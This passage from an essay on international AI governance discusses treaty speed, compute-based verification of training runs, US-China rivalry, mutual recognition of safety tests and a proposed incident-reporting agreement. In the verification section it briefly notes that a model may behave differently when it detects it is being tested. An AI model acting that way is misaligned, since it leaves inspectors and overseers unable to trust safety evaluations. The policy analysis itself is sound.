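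The last advantage is speed. The June order gave American agencies 60 days to set up a testing procedure, while the Framework Convention had one ratification after two years. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to act immediately. He calls for countries to require a licence before a model is developed and another before it is released, and to exclude companies that don't meet basic safety requirements. The EU could credibly threaten to exclude companies because its market is so large. A small country might lose more than the company it excluded, and it may have nobody able to judge whether a model is safe.

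Treaties don't have to be slow, as the nuclear notification agreement showed. The AI Act took more than five years to reach enforcement, even though it covers only one region. The subject of an agreement and the level of alarm about it seem to affect its speed at least as much as the number of countries involved.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of earlier international regimes. They found that a central body could have more political weight and make it harder for countries to pick the forum that suits them, but it could also be slow and brittle, and would have to choose between demanding rules and wide membership. The New Delhi declaration attracted wide support but contained no concrete commitments, while neither the United States nor China joined the September call for mandatory testing. Cihon, Maas and Kemp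 also warned that a badly designed central regime could be worse than fragmentation, because governments would find it hard to replace. On the evidence so far, this risk is a good reason to centralise warnings first and leave most other rules to national and regional authorities.

### Verification, rivalry and American resistance

A government that accepts limits on its own developers will want to know that other countries are enforcing the same limits. The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check. Suppose a chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days:

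29,000 × 100 × 86,400 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 10^26

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A data centre of that size uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes and is hard to hide. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would need only a tenth as many chips, so a treaty that used the European threshold would be harder to police.

Even at the larger site, an outside observer could not tell whether the chips were being used to train one very large model, train several smaller ones or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need the company's records or special monitoring equipment. Checking safety tests is harder still, because somebody has to run the model, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. An inspector with that much access might also learn trade or military secrets.

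Those secrets matter most between the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI computing power. Tanner and colleagues described the divide between the two countries as widening in the summer of 2026. Each has reason to fear that it would slow down under an agreement while the other cheated. They can still endorse the same text, as they did at Bletchley and New Delhi, but neither text provided for inspections.

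President Trump also objects to the idea itself. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The Democrats' victory in Congress does not remove the obstacle, because a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate and a president willing to ratify it. A president can join a non-binding body without a Senate vote, so a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would be easier for the United States to accept.

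The Trump administration might be more open to a group that it leads. At a G7 lunch with Trump in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but that the lunch produced no binding outcome. Such an alliance could bring together most of the leading developers' home governments, but China would have little reason to follow its rules.

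### Smaller agreements

Governments could recognise each other's test results without agreeing on what to do about them. The EU and the United States can already rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. For AI, the US testing centre might find that a new model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The AI Office could accept that figure without repeating the tests, then decide that the risk was too high for Europe even if American officials disagreed.

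This would save work for developers and for the AI Office's small evaluation unit. But both sides would have to test in comparable ways, which the network of testing institutes has started to address in its joint guidance. They would also need to trust each other's independence, and informal reporting by the American centre's staff to the White House makes that harder. The classified benchmarks for covered frontier models could also be impossible to share.

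A declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 is a step in this direction. Six governments, ten companies and several civil society groups agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also plan a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The American and British governments did not sign either, so the two best-known government testers have not promised to use the format.

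Countries without frontier developers could also bargain as a group. Researchers writing for Uppsala University (2026) argue that, without such a group, mid-sized economies such as Sweden must either depend on foreign models that another state may withhold or limit their use of AI and fall behind. The export controls of June showed that the first risk is real. A partnership could pool money and expertise, though it would start far behind the United States and China in computing power.

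OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on their own alternative, a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join the Authority, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. Without similar legislation, the AI body would be weaker than the Authority because a developer could leave.

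People who disagree about much else support an agreement on incidents. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast reporting and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share information about threats. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported.

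*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, also argues for starting small. It claims that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and gives civil aviation as an example. That overstates the history, because governments signed a general convention on air navigation in 1919, the year daily flights between London and Paris began. But the paper makes a practical proposal for a standard definition of a critical incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours.

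The suggested definition includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and behaviour outside intended limits. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, which existing AI laws probably did not cover. The agreement would also need a duty to pass reports on to affected countries.
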